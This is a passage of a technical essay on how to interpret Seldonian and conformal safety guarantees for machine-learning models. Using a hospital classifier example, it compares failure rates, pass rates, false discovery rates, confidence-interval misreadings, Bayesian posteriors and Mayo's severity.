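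The hospital can use the safety data to choose among many thresholds here, although such a search can break a Seldonian guarantee. This is allowed for the same reason as testing classifiers in a fixed order: the threshold at which the true miss rate reaches 10% doesn't depend on the sample. The chosen threshold can be unsafe only if it lies above that point, which requires at most 84 of the 1,000 records to score below that point. The chance of this is 4.9%, however many thresholds the hospital considers. The procedure's failure rate is therefore almost equal to δ, whereas a typical Seldonian algorithm's tends to be far lower.

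Vovk also ran an experiment on 4,601 emails, some of them spam, with a target error rate of 5% and 999 calibration examples. Over eight random splits, the error rate on 1,000 test emails ranged from 4.1% to 7.7% and exceeded 5% in six. Some of this variation is noise in the test sets, and the splits overlap, but the results show how far the error rate in one run can be from the target average.

These results are specific to the method. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) states that no similar finite-sample result was then known for distribution-free methods other than split conformal prediction. A user who has a different marginal guarantee and no such theorem can rely only on Markov's inequality.

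### The link to PAC guarantees

Vovk describes (ε, δ)-validity as a PAC-type definition, so it has the same two parameters as the hospital's guarantee. A marginal guarantee has only one parameter, α, which must cover both the ordinary misses of a good classifier and the extra misses of a bad one.

The distinction is older than machine learning and appears in classical statistics with tolerance regions, which are built from a sample to contain future observations. Vovk notes that there are two versions, one that contains a given proportion of the population on average and one that contains that proportion with probability at least 1 − δ. Conformal predictors can be either, depending on their settings.

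### How Conformal Policy Control compares the two

Prinster and colleagues compare Seldonian algorithms with their own method in an appendix to *Conformal Policy Control*. Their method starts from a policy already known to be safe and a new one optimised for performance. It caps how many times more likely any action can be under the new policy than under the safe one, and uses data from earlier policies to choose the loosest cap that keeps estimated average harm within α.

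The theorem's limit on expected harm is slightly above α. It equals α + max(α, *B* − α) × *s*, where *s* measures the relative change in the cap when one data point is replaced. With α = 0.10, *B* = 1 and *s* = 0.01, the limit is 10.9%. The theorem also assumes exact weights for the past data. Computing these weights is intractable, so the practical version uses estimates. By the standard Thomas and colleagues apply to their own algorithms, this would make the practical version "quasi".

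The appendix describes the Seldonian guarantee as a high-probability bound and the conformal one as a bound on expected value, and says that neither strictly dominates. The two hypothetical algorithms above show the same thing. The appendix also says that high-probability bounds protect against worst-case outcomes, while expected-value bounds "permit occasional constraint violations". But the Seldonian bound limits only how often bad outcomes happen, not how bad they are, and an expected-value bound can permit frequent violations, as the 48% in the table shows.

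According to the paper, the greatest difference is that its method can make an unsafe policy usable by restraining it, whereas a Seldonian algorithm can only certify its own solutions. I think this overstates the contrast, since the 2015 algorithm of Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh already restrains a new policy by mixing it with the existing one before the safety test.

The appendix also says that Seldonian users can specify constraints such as "the probability of causing harm should be at most 5%". Read literally, that better describes a marginal guarantee with α = 0.05 than a Seldonian one. For the hospital, δ = 0.05 limits only the probability of returning a bad classifier. The limit on missed patients belongs inside *g*, as in the tumour example of Thomas and colleagues. To keep the overall chance of a miss within 5% using only a Seldonian guarantee, the hospital could choose ε =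 0.04 and δ = 0.01. The chance is then at most 0.04 + 0.01 × 0.96 = 4.96%, if the fallback also stays within 4%.

### Which limit suits which decision

A limit on the average suits someone who bears the total harm from models trained on many separate datasets. For example, a health service might tune a classifier separately for each of 500 hospitals and want to limit the number of missed patients nationwide. It can accept that some hospitals do worse than 10% if others do better.

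*Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) gives a guarantee of this kind for deciding whom to treat. The probability that the rule treats a new person whom the treatment would harm is at most α, where both the data and the person are random. If one rule is used on *m* new people, the expected number harmed is at most *m*α, but the actual number may be far from the expected one because everyone shares the same rule. For example, a hospital that uses the half-and-half algorithm above and sees 1,000 people with the disease expects 100 misses before it draws its data, but then gets either none or about 200.

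A limit on bad models suits a hospital that will train once and use the result for years, especially if crossing the threshold itself has consequences, such as a regulator withdrawing approval. Good results on datasets the hospital never drew don't help its patients if its own classifier is bad. Prinster and colleagues call the marginal guarantee the natural one for deciding whether a policy is safe to deploy across a population. Unlike the δ guarantee, though, it doesn't limit how often the deployed policy exceeds α in that population, because its average also runs over draws of the calibration data.

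The stricter form makes a method more conservative. Prinster and colleagues filtered false claims out of a language model's medical answers and compared their method with Learn Then Test, which gives a high-probability guarantee. Their method kept at least as many of the true claims, and often many more. They attribute the difference to the concentration inequalities that Learn Then Test uses. In the hospital example, too, the inequality matters more than the form of the guarantee. Moving from a limit on average harm to a δ limit lowers the cut-off from 99 misses to 84, and using Hoeffding's inequality instead of the binomial distribution lowers it further, to 60.

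The choice between the two kinds of limit sometimes depends on which theorem applies. *CARE* (2026), a safety layer for AI summaries of medical documents, uses conformal risk control to limit the expected loss from invented content. It uses Learn Then Test for omissions because the omission check has two settings to tune, and the standard theorem for conformal risk control covers only one.

Neither form guarantees anything for a particular kind of patient. Vovk describes a predictor with an overall error rate of 5% that errs on 10% of men and no women. He also proves that an exact guarantee for every possible description of a patient is useless when descriptions vary continuously, because the predictor would have to include each possible answer nearly all the time. A hospital worried about a few known groups can instead write a separate rule for each, with its own *g* and δ.

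## What share of the deployed models can be bad

The failure rate is a share of all runs, including those that end in NSF. But patients and regulators encounter only the models that passed the safety test and were returned, and the unsafe share of those can be far higher than δ.

### Counting only the models that pass

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each draw a dataset from the same population and run the same algorithm at δ = 0.05. The search usually fails to get below the limit, so 800 of the candidates are unsafe, with a miss rate of about 10.1%, and 200 are safe, with a miss rate of about 8.7%. The exact binomial test allows at most 84 misses in 1,000 records. Each of these unsafe candidates has about a 4% chance of passing, and each safe one has about a 40% chance, so 32 unsafe classifiers and 80 safe ones pass.

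The failure rate is 32/1,000 = 3.2%, which is within the guarantee. But only 112 hospitals deploy a classifier, and 32 of them, about 29%, deploy an unsafe one.

In general, with the bar read as "given that",

Pr(unsafe | returned) = failure rate / Pr(returned) ≤ δ / Pr(returned).

Pr(returned) is the pass rate, the share of runs that return a model. Here it is 11.2%, so the bound is 0.05/0.112, or about 45%. The proof of the guarantee gives a tighter limit on the failure rate, δ × Pr(candidate unsafe), and therefore

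Pr(unsafe | returned) ≤ δ × Pr(candidate unsafe) / Pr(returned).

If 80% of candidates are unsafe, about 36% of the deployed models can be unsafe. The actual share is 29% because unsafe candidates pass 4% of the time rather than the full 5%.

The next table keeps those two chances of passing, 4% and 40%, and changes only the quality of the candidates.

| Unsafe candidates | Failure rate | Pass rate | Unsafe share of deployed classifiers |
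|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8% | 32.8% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 22.0% | 9.1% |
| 80% | 3.2% | 11.2% | 28.6% |
| 95% | 3.8% | 5.8% | 65.5% |
| 100% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 100% |

The algorithm satisfies the guarantee in every row, including the last, where every deployed classifier is bad. This can happen even when the test works correctly, for example if the records don't contain enough information for any classifier to miss fewer than 10% of cases. The algorithm should then always return NSF. It does so in 96% of runs, and the deployed classifiers all come from the other 4%.

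### False discoveries

This problem is familiar in statistics because a safety test is a significance test. The null hypothesis is that the candidate is unsafe, and a candidate passes when the test rejects that hypothesis. The type I error rate is the chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis. The false discovery rate is roughly the share of rejections that are mistaken.

The 32 bad classifiers are 4% of the 800 unsafe candidates (the type I error rate), 3.2% of the 1,000 runs (the failure rate), and 29% of the 112 returned models, which corresponds to the false discovery rate. The safety test keeps the type I error rate at or below δ, and the failure rate can't be higher than that, but the test doesn't limit the share of returned models that are bad.

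In 1989, Sorić asked how many of a set of statistical discoveries could be false. For *n* experiments at level α that yield *r* discoveries, one of his formulas is α*n*/*r*, which has the same form as δ / Pr(returned). He also gave a sharper one for rejected null hypotheses:

largest possible false share = (*n*/*r* − 1) × α/(1 − α).

We can see why by counting the NSFs. At δ = 0.05, an unsafe candidate fails the test at least 95% of the time, so we should expect at least 19 unsafe candidates to fail for every one that passes. The 1,000 hospitals had 888 NSFs, and even if all of them were unsafe candidates, the expected number of unsafe classifiers that passed would be at most 888/19, or about 47. That is 42% of the 112 classifiers that passed. The share would reach 42% if every safe candidate passed and every unsafe one passed exactly 5% of the time.

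This formula needs only the level and the pass rate, which is useful because the hospitals can count NSFs but not unsafe candidates. *Soric’s Maximum False Discovery Rate* (2020), a post on *Replication Index*, a blog about the reliability of published research, describes a similar obstacle to measuring false discoveries. Nobody can count the true null hypotheses, since the true effect sizes are unknown.

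Sorić's sharper formula assumes that each run puts one candidate through a test with a type I error rate of at most δ, but some algorithms satisfy the Seldonian inequality in another way. For example, a hospital that tunes a conformal threshold to allow 84 misses in 1,000 records gets a threshold on every run, and 4.9% of those thresholds miss more than 10% of cases. Because no run returns NSF, the sharper formula would wrongly put the unsafe share at zero. For such a method the hospital has to use δ / Pr(returned), which gives 5%.

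Benjamini and Hochberg named the false discovery rate in 1995. Under their definition, the false share is zero when there are no discoveries, much as the Seldonian guarantee counts NSF as safe. For a single run, the false share is 1 if the algorithm returns an unsafe model and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the failure rate. A hospital could therefore correctly report a false discovery rate of at most 5% and still mislead readers, because more than 5% of the models it deploys can be unsafe.

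Storey (2003), in *The Positive False Discovery Rate*, introduced a version that avoids this by averaging only over cases with at least one discovery. For one run, this is Pr(unsafe | returned). Storey also showed that it equals a Bayesian posterior probability when the test statistics come from a mixture of true and false null hypotheses. That probability depends on the share of candidates that were unsafe before the test, and δ contains no information about that share.

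The gap between the two error rates can be large. Lang (2023), in *How Credible is the Credibility Revolution?*, modelled the *t*-statistics published in leading economics journals. His preferred model implies that 41% of the rejected null hypotheses with |*t*| below 10 are likely to be false rejections, as are 65% of those only narrowly rejected. A *t* of 1.96 is enough for significance at the usual 5% level, but *t* would have to be 5.48 for the null hypothesis to have just a 5% probability of being true. Researchers in this field know what a 5% test is, but the figures don't carry over to safety tests, because they are estimates from a model and journals select what they publish.

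### How the two shares get confused

People who describe the guarantee often replace "all runs" with "returned models" without noticing. In their appendix on Seldonian algorithms, Prinster and colleagues write that "with probability at least 1−δ, the deployed policy satisfies the specified constraints". This is true if "the deployed policy" means whatever policy is in use after the run, including the old policy after an NSF, and if the old policy is safe. Most readers will take it to mean a new policy that the algorithm returned. Under that reading, the probability for the 1,000 hospitals would be 71%, not 95%.

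The appendix also calls the Seldonian bounds "conditional". Presumably this refers to the error rate for a fixed training set, as in training-conditional validity. It can't mean conditional on the algorithm returning a solution, because the inequality gives no such bound.

Another slip is to describe δ as a guarantee of success. *Beyond Prediction* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) presents THEIA, a Seldonian classification algorithm that limits the later effects of its predictions on people. The paper states in its list of contributions that THEIA returns a solution satisfying the constraints with probability at least 1 − δ. This is formally correct, since NSF counts as a solution that satisfies them, but the hospitals get a safe classifier on only 80 of 1,000 runs. The paper's formal definition describes δ much more clearly, as the admissible probability of returning a model with unacceptable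 effects.

Chittepu and colleagues make a related mistake in the last step of their proof for HC-RLHF, their language-model algorithm. The proof bounds the probability that a candidate is unsafe and also passes the test. The conclusion leaves out the condition that the candidate passes, so it applies to every candidate, including those the test rejects.

In the hospital example, the argument covers the 32 unsafe candidates that pass, but the conclusion would also have to cover the 768 that fail. Every step before the conclusion holds, but the conclusion is false because only 20% of the candidates are safe. It is also false as a claim about returned candidates, of which only 71% are safe.

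The theorem still holds, and the authors would only have to delete the sentence about the candidate. Their experiment wouldn't have exposed the problem because every candidate in it passed.

### Why the share is usually smaller

The candidate search in the 1,000-hospital example was very bad. Ordinary candidate selection favors models predicted to pass, so 90% of a more typical set of candidates might have a miss rate of 7.3%, which is about the target when the search doubles the margin. Such a classifier passes the exact test about 92% of the time. If the other 10% of candidates have a miss rate of 10.1%, about 825 safe classifiers and 4 unsafe ones pass out of 1,000, so 0.5% of deployed classifiers are unsafe, a tenth of δ.

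The unsafe share of deployed classifiers also depends on how far the unsafe candidates exceed the limit. If the 800 unsafe candidates in the original example had missed 12% of cases, we would expect well below one to pass, and the unsafe share would be under 0.2%. A large share of the deployed classifiers can be unsafe here only if most of the unsafe ones are barely over the limit. A hospital with a miss rate of 10.1% misses one more case in 1,000 than the rule allows.

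This reassurance depends on the test having enough data to distinguish a slight excess from a large one. In the earlier example with 1,000 malignant tumours, a network with three times the permitted miss rate still passes the *t* test about 5% of the time.

The theoretical reply to the worst case is a consistency theorem. Metevier and colleagues proved one in 2019 for RobinHood, a Seldonian algorithm for contextual bandits, where a system chooses an action for each person and observes only the result of that action. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, adapted the proof to their classification algorithm ELF. As the number of training records *n* goes to infinity,

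Pr(*a*(*D*) ≠ NSF and *g*(*a*(*D*)) ≤ 0) → 1.

The algorithm therefore almost always returns a model, and the model is safe. As the pass rate approaches 1, the bound δ / Pr(returned) falls toward δ. The theorem implies the stronger result that the true share of unsafe models among those returned goes to zero, because the probability of returning a safe model approaches 1.

The theorem has three main conditions beyond those of the guarantee itself. The function that scores candidates must be reasonably smooth. A model's measured loss must converge to its true loss as data accumulate. And at least one safe model must lie off the boundary between safe and unsafe.

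The hospital example illustrates the last condition. If some classifier misses 8% of cases, it is two percentage points below the 10% limit. The margin for sampling error shrinks as the safety data grow, and once it is well below two points, the classifier will almost always pass. If the best possible classifier misses exactly 10%, it will pass the exact test at most 5% of the time, however much data there is. If every classifier misses more than 10%, the theorem doesn't apply.

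The experiments with ELF show pass rates at realistic sample sizes. Weber and colleagues trained classifiers on records of young people leaving foster care in the United States to predict who would find a full-time job. One rule required that the new classifier's later effect on White youth be no worse than the existing classifier's, and a second rule required the same for Black youth. Each rule had δ = 0.1. The later effect was a synthetic measure, so the researchers could set how strongly it depended on the predictions.

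ELF never returned a model when it had fewer than 1,000 records, but with 4,096 records it returned one 91% of the time in the main experiment. At that rate, δ / Pr(returned) is 11% for each rule, and Sorić's sharper formula gives 1.1%, provided the test's error rate is at most δ. In 500 trials, the researchers found no unfair classifier among those returned.

They then weakened the link between predictions and later effects. ELF needed more data as the link weakened, but it returned models at every strength above zero. At zero, predictions don't affect anyone's later situation, so every classifier has the same expected effect as the existing one. All the models then lie on the boundary, apart from sampling error in the threshold, and the consistency theorem gives no guarantee.

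These theorems describe a limit, so a user can't work out from them how much data is enough. The bound on the share of deployed models that are bad is weakest when there is little data or the rule is hard to meet, which is also when NSF is most common.

Choosing a smaller δ reduces the unsafe share less than one might expect. In the example with 800 unsafe candidates and 200 safe ones, suppose the hospitals cut δ from 0.05 to 0.005. The exact cut-off drops from 84 misses to 75. About 2 unsafe classifiers and 19 safe ones then pass, so the unsafe share is still about 10%. If the hospitals instead kept δ at 0.05 and collected 4,000 safety records each, the unsafe share would fall to about 12%, and about 175 safe classifiers would pass, nine times as many as with the smaller δ.

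### Asking for the pass rate

Anyone relying on a Seldonian guarantee should therefore ask for the pass rate as well as δ. In their tests of five fairness rules, Thomas and colleagues plotted how often each algorithm returned a model next to its failure rate at each amount of training data. They also say that a designer's objective should give a low score to an algorithm that always returns NSF, and that an algorithm is better if it returns NSF less often.

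For δ = 0.05, the pass rate limits the unsafe share of returned models as follows.

| Pass rate | Limit from δ / Pr(returned) | Limit from Sorić's sharper formula |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.6% | 0.6% |
| 75% | 6.7% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 10% | 5.3% |
| 25% | 20% | 15.8% |
| 10% | 50% | 47.4% |
| 5% | 100% | 100% |

The last column falls to 5% at a pass rate of 1/(2 − δ), or about 51%. So if an algorithm with a valid safety test returns a model on more than about 51% of its runs, at most 5% of the returned models are unsafe, and the common misreading happens to be true. At lower pass rates, the limit rises quickly.

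The pass rate must come from runs like the hospital's own, with the same rule, the same δ, a similar population and about as many records. A vendor's pass rate for 100,000 records is of little use to a hospital with 3,000. A reported failure rate of 3% could be a share of all runs or of returned models, so it also helps to ask which is meant.

A pass rate is much easier to measure than a failure rate, because anyone can see whether a run ended in NSF. If ten independent runs all return a model, the pass rate is at least 74% with 95% confidence, and the sharper formula then limits the unsafe share to about 1.8%. But a high pass rate is reassuring only if the safety test is valid, because a classifier that has memorised the safety records also passes every time.

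## What may be concluded about one deployed model

A hospital that receives a classifier from a Seldonian algorithm wants to know whether that classifier is safe. The failure rate and the share of returned models that are unsafe both describe many runs of the algorithm, but the hospital's classifier came from a single run.

Suppose two hospitals each run the algorithm with the *t* test at δ = 0.05. The first hospital's classifier misses 85 of its 1,000 safety records, the most the test allows, and the second hospital's misses 20. Both hospitals can quote the same guarantee, but the second has much stronger evidence that its classifier is safe.

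### Why the formula gives no probability for one model

As Thomas and colleagues point out, the probability that a given model is safe is either 0 or 1. The argument goes back to Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals. In *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (1937), he defined probability as the share of objects in a set that have some property. The average income of Londoners in 1935 is a single number, so the set contains one object, and the probability that this number lies between £100 and £300 is 0 or 1. Another of his examples was the thousandth decimal of π, which he didn't know but which was not random. The true miss rate of a finished classifier is also a fixed number, even if it is unknown.

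A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Before the sample is drawn, the ends of the interval are random and have a 95% probability of enclosing the true value. Afterward, both the ends and the true value are fixed. Neyman asked whether the 95% probability still applied to that particular interval and answered "obviously in the negative" (quoted in Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015, *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*). The safety test relies on an upper confidence bound, so its confidence level also doesn't give the probability that a particular classifier that passed is safe.

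But Neyman didn't claim that his theory of probability was the only legitimate one. He compared choosing a theory of probability to choosing between Euclidean and non-Euclidean geometry. He noted that in Harold Jeffreys's rival theory, economic knowledge could give the London income a probability between 0 and 1. So the "0 or 1" follows from Neyman's definition of probability. It shows that the Pr in the Seldonian inequality can't refer to one finished model, but it doesn't determine how confident the hospital should be in its classifier.

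### How researchers read confidence intervals

People who use confidence intervals in their work often misread them. *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues, 2014) surveyed psychology students and researchers in the Netherlands: 442 first-year students with no training in statistical inference, 34 master's students, and 120 researchers, who were PhD students and faculty members. The questionnaire described a professor who reports a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.4 for a mean. Participants marked six statements about this interval as true or false, and all six were false.

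Hoekstra and colleagues found that 59% of the researchers and 58% of the first-year students accepted the statement that the true mean has a 95% probability of lying between 0.1 and 0.4. On average, the researchers accepted 3.45 of the six statements and the first-year students accepted 3.51. Only 3% of the researchers rejected all six, and researchers who rated their own statistical experience highly did no better than the rest.

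Some of the answers are open to dispute. For example, 55% of the researchers agreed that "we can be 95% confident" that the mean lies in the interval, a phrase that proponents of confidence intervals use themselves. Miller and Ulrich questioned whether the respondents had understood the statements as the survey intended. *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (2015), a reply from the survey team, defended the survey.

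Later evidence supports the same conclusion, though. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed about 12 studies of how people read confidence intervals, with over 5,700 participants. The studies consistently found misreadings, and more experienced participants did not consistently do better. Even some of the researchers who wrote the questionnaires misread the intervals, and one study marked as its best answer that the true value had a "95% likelihood" of lying inside the interval. These studies concern confidence intervals, but a hospital manager who reads δ = 0.05 as a 5% chance that the classifier is unsafe also treats a property of the procedure as a property of a single result.

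Morey and colleagues use the example of a lost submarine to show why this inference can fail. The submarine is 10 metres long and has a rescue hatch exactly in the middle. Two bubbles rise from random points along its length, and rescuers on the surface must use them to locate the hatch. One method is to take the stretch between the bubbles as the interval. Each bubble is equally likely to come from either side of the hatch, so the two come from opposite sides half the time. The stretch between them therefore contains the hatch half the time, which makes it a valid 50% confidence interval.

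Now suppose the bubbles appear 9 metres apart. They can't both have come from the same half of a 10-metre submarine, so the hatch is certainly between them. If they appear half a metre apart, the interval contains the hatch only about 5% of the time. In general, for bubbles *d* metres apart, with *d* below 5, the interval contains the hatch with probability *d*/(10 − *d*). The 50% is correct as an average over all pairs of bubbles, but the rescuers can see how far apart their own two are and should take that distance into account.

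### A rule for acting

Neyman thought a confidence interval should guide what people do, without measuring what they should believe. In *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics* (1977), he called this "inductive behavior" and contrasted it with R. A. Fisher's "inductive reasoning." The statistician chooses a rule for turning observations into actions based on how often it leads to the right action. In a passage that Morey and colleagues quote, Neyman describes using an interval as deciding to act as though the true value lay inside it. He adds that this decision involves no belief about the value.

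Seldonian algorithms fit Neyman's theory of testing, which starts from two possible errors, one of which is more important to avoid. The user decides which one, a choice Neyman regarded as subjective. The test keeps the probability of the more important error at or below a chosen level and, within that limit, makes the other error as rare as possible. For the hospital, the worse error is to deploy an unsafe classifier, so the test puts the burden of proof on the claim that the classifier is safe. The lesser error is to return NSF when the candidate is safe.

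An advantage of this approach is that it requires no assumptions about how good the candidates tend to be. The hospital can follow the rule, deploy whatever passes, and truthfully say that it used a procedure designed to keep the failure rate at or below 5%, though that limit is only approximate with the *t* test. On Neyman's view, the theory was not meant to provide a probability for this one classifier.

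But the rule treats the two hospitals identically, since both classifiers pass. If a health service could deploy only one, it would choose the one with 20 misses, but a rule with only the actions "return" and "NSF" doesn't distinguish them. The health service could instead set a more detailed rule in advance, such as deploying classifiers with up to 60 misses without conditions and those with 61 to 85 misses under closer supervision.

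Changing δ afterwards to distinguish them would be a mistake. The second hospital can't claim a guarantee at δ of one in a billion just because its classifier, with 20 misses, would have passed at that level. Its algorithm was set to accept up to 85 misses, and its failure rate results from that setting. Lytsy and colleagues describe the same confusion in ordinary significance testing. A *p*-value is a property of the observed data, while a significance level, like δ, is a property of the procedure and has to be fixed in advance.

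### δ as a degree of belief

Suppose someone draws a ball from an urn in which 5% of the balls are red, and you know nothing else about the draw. It seems reasonable to be 5% confident that the ball is red, even though its colour is already settled. Philosophers call this step, from a known frequency to a single case, "direct inference". Ian Hacking and Henry Kyburg defended versions of it. Kyburg's version also covers cases where you know only a range for the frequency, which suits a guarantee that the failure rate is between 0 and δ.

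The argument works before the algorithm runs. The hospital knows that at most about 5% of runs return an unsafe classifier, and it has no reason to think that its own run will be unusual. It can therefore be at least about 95% confident that its run will not return an unsafe classifier. This confidence remains reasonable after the run, as long as nobody knows whether the result is a classifier or NSF.

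When the hospital opens the envelope and finds a classifier, it learns that its run belongs to the smaller group of runs that returned a model. The unsafe share of that group can be far higher than 5%. The hospital also reads that the classifier missed 85 records, which narrows the group further. Kyburg's approach favours the most specific group for which we have adequate information about frequencies, but the guarantee limits the unsafe share only for the group of all runs.

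Morey and colleagues reject a version of this argument in which a 95% interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value "in the absence of any other information". They call the mistake the fundamental confidence fallacy. I think the qualification is sound, but it almost never applies, because anyone who has seen the interval has other information.

An algorithm can satisfy the Seldonian inequality without using the safety records at all. For example, it could roll a twenty-sided die and return its candidate only if the die shows a 1. An unsafe candidate would then pass 5% of the time, so the algorithm satisfies the inequality at δ = 0.05 for every population. But a safe candidate would also pass 5% of the time, so passing is no evidence that the classifier is safe. If 80% of the candidates are unsafe, 80% of the returned ones are unsafe too. Morey and colleagues make the same point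 with a "trivial" 50% interval that contains either everything or almost nothing, depending on which bubble appeared first.

### Features of the data that change the error rate

The distance between the bubbles is useful to the rescuers because the interval's reliability varies with it. Buehler (1959), in *Some Validity Criteria for Statistical Inferences*, strictly defined such features. A relevant subset is a group of possible datasets, recognisable from the data alone, in which the interval contains the true value at a rate that differs from the stated one. The rate must differ in the same direction, and by at least some fixed amount, whatever the true value is. Someone who noticed such a group could make money by betting against the stated confidence level.

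The fact that the algorithm returned a model is the simplest example of information that changes the rate, although it falls just short of the strict definition. Under the exact binomial bound, a classifier passes with at most 84 misses. If its true miss rate is 8%, the upper bound is too low on about 4.3% of all batches of safety records. The classifier passes on about 70% of batches, including every batch on which the bound is too low, so the bound is too low on about 6% of the batches it passes. If the true miss rate is exactly 10%, the bound is too low on 4.9% of all batches, but on every batch the classifier passes.

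Learning that the classifier passed never makes the bound more reliable and often makes it less reliable. For a very good classifier, the change is close to zero because it passes almost every time. Passing is therefore not a relevant subset under Buehler's definition, which requires a minimum change for every true value.

Robinson (1976) proved that the usual Student's *t* intervals have no relevant subsets in which the stated confidence is too high. In betting terms, no strategy of betting that the confidence is too high has a positive expected return for every possible true value. But the theorem applies to normally distributed data, so it does not cover the hospital's records, which are zeros and ones.

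In the earlier example with 1,000 malignant tumours, the *t* method gives an upper bound of exactly 0% if the classifier misses none of them. That bound is wrong for any classifier whose true miss rate is above zero. The datasets with no misses are therefore a relevant subset of the worst kind, because the stated confidence is 95% but the coverage on those datasets is zero for every such classifier.

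A chance imbalance in the safety records can also change how likely an unsafe classifier is to pass. Suppose half the cases in the population are advanced and half are early, and a classifier misses 2% of the advanced cases and just over 18% of the early ones. Its overall miss rate is just over 10%, so it is unsafe. Averaged over all batches, it passes the exact test slightly less than 5% of the time. Its chance of passing is about 11% if the batch happens to contain 530 advanced cases and 470 early ones, and about 4% if the split is even.

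The hospital can count the advanced cases in its batch. If it also knows their share in the population, it can tell that its batch was easier than average. It could then calculate the miss rate for each type of case and weight the two rates by their population shares. To keep the guarantee, it would have to build this correction into the test before seeing the results.

The number of misses is usually the most informative feature. In the earlier example with 1,000 hospitals, 29% of the returned classifiers were unsafe, but the rate was about 44% among those with exactly 84 misses and about 7% among those with 70. Robinson later noted in *Conditional Properties of Statistical Procedures* (1979) that the few general results about such subsets mostly connected good behaviour with Bayesian methods, which automatically take the number of misses into account because they start from the observed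 data.

### A posterior probability

A Bayesian assigns probabilities to the possible miss rates before the test (the prior), then uses the number of misses to update them (the updated probabilities are the posterior). The posterior gives the kind of statement most people want from δ, such as "given these data, there is a 6% probability that this classifier is unsafe".

That is the answer for the classifier with 85 misses if every miss rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely beforehand. For the classifier with 20 misses, the same prior gives a probability of practically zero.

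Suppose instead that the hospital has used this search method many times and thinks it had a 90% chance of producing a classifier with an 11% miss rate and a 10% chance of producing one with an 8% miss rate. A count of exactly 85 misses is about 26 times as likely with an 8% miss rate as with an 11% one. The odds that the classifier was unsafe were 9 to 1 before the test, so they are about 9 to 26 after it, which is a probability of about 26%. If the hospital had given the 8% miss rate a 90% chance and the 11% rate a 10% chance, the probability would be about 0.4%.

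Before the test, the uniform prior and the pessimistic one both gave a 90% probability that the classifier was unsafe. For the uniform prior, this is because nine-tenths of the range from 0% to 100% lies above the limit. The two priors lead to different answers because the uniform prior puts most of its weight on miss rates far above the limit, such as 30% or 70%, and 85 misses rule those out. The pessimistic prior puts all of its unsafe weight at 11%, which is much harder to distinguish from 8%. So the hospital needs to know how far its unsafe candidates tend to exceed the limit, as well as how common they are.

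The need for a prior was also the first objection to Neyman's theory. When Neyman presented confidence intervals in 1934, the statistician Arthur Bowley wondered whether the confidence was a "confidence trick". Morey and colleagues report that Bowley said one learns only that either the true value is within the limits or something improbable has happened. To choose between the two, one has to judge how likely the various values were beforehand.

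Neyman avoided priors because the quantity to be estimated is usually a constant, so it has no probability distribution, and because the statistician rarely knows the distribution even when there is one. The first reason is much weaker for a Seldonian algorithm. The candidate depends on the training data, so its miss rate varies from run to run, and among the runs that end with 85 misses, the share with an unsafe candidate is an ordinary frequency. The second reason still holds, because the hospital doesn't know how the candidates' miss rates are distributed.

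A prior can also turn out to be plainly wrong. Under the pessimistic prior, 20 misses make an 11% miss rate almost impossible, so the posterior probability that the classifier is unsafe is about 4 in 100 billion. But the only alternative in that prior is an 8% miss rate, which would produce 20 or fewer misses less than once in a trillion batches. A sensible hospital would conclude that its prior had left something out. The classifier might be much better than anyone expected, or the training data might have included some of the safety records, in which case the 20 misses would be very little evidence that it is safe.

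### How likely the test was to catch an unsafe model

The philosopher Deborah Mayo defends a way to judge a single result without a prior. In her account, data are good evidence for a claim if they agree with it and the test would very probably have given a result that fit the claim less well if the claim were false. She calls this probability the severity of the test. Unlike δ, it depends on the result the hospital actually got.

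The claim is that the classifier misses at most 10% of cases. If its miss rate were just over 10%, it would miss more than 85 of the 1,000 records about 94% of the time, so the claim has passed with a severity of 94%. For the classifier with 20 misses, the severity is practically 100%.

A hospital can also calculate the lowest upper bound on the miss rate that its data support with 95% severity. That bound is 2.9% with 20 misses and about 10.1% with 85. The hospital with 20 misses therefore has good evidence that its miss rate is far below its legal or clinical limit, while the hospital with 85 has only just enough evidence to claim that its rate is near the limit.

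| | 85 misses | 20 misses |
|---|---|---|
| δ | 5% | 5% |
| Probability of being unsafe, uniform prior | 6% | practically zero |
| Probability of being unsafe, prior of 90% on 11% and 10% on 8% | 26% | practically zero |
| Probability of being unsafe, prior of 10% on 11% and 90% on 8% | 0.4% | practically zero |
| Severity of "misses at most 10%" | 94% | practically 100% |
| Lowest limit with a severity of 95% | 10.1% | 2.9% |

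By the same reasoning, NSF doesn't show that a candidate is unsafe. Morey and colleagues note that Mayo and Aris Spanos call it a "fallacy of acceptance" to accept a hypothesis merely because a test failed to reject it. A candidate with 90 misses fails the safety test, but with the uniform prior it has about an 84% probability of being safe.

The twenty-sided die test doesn't meet the requirement that the data agree with the claim, even though an unsafe classifier would fail it 95% of the time. A roll of 1 agrees no better with the claim that the classifier is safe than with the claim that it isn't.

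Bayesians object that severity ignores how common unsafe classifiers are. With the pessimistic prior, the claim that the first hospital's classifier is safe has a severity of 94% but a 26% probability of being false. Mayo replies to such objections that a group's record isn't evidence about one of its members. This reply is persuasive when someone judges a student by the average results of their home town, but it is weaker here because the group consists of the same algorithm's earlier attempts at the same task. A hospital that knew most of those attempts had been unsafe would be reckless to ignore that record. Severity measures the strength of the evidence from this test, and the hospital also needs the other evidence it has.

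Severity does depend on how the hospital found its classifier. Suppose the hospital had tested 20 classifiers on the same safety records and reported only the best one, with 85 misses. If all 20 had miss rates just over 10% and their errors were independent, there would be about a 72% chance that at least one had 85 or fewer misses, so the severity would fall from 94% to 28%. A posterior probability doesn't necessarily change in this way, which is a well-known point of dispute between Bayesians and those who, like Mayo, judge evidence by a test's error rates.

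### Should the algorithm constrain belief instead?

Thomas and colleagues considered and rejected an alternative in which the algorithm may return any model that it believes to be safe. They write this condition as

*B*(θ is safe | *D*) ≥ 1 − δ,

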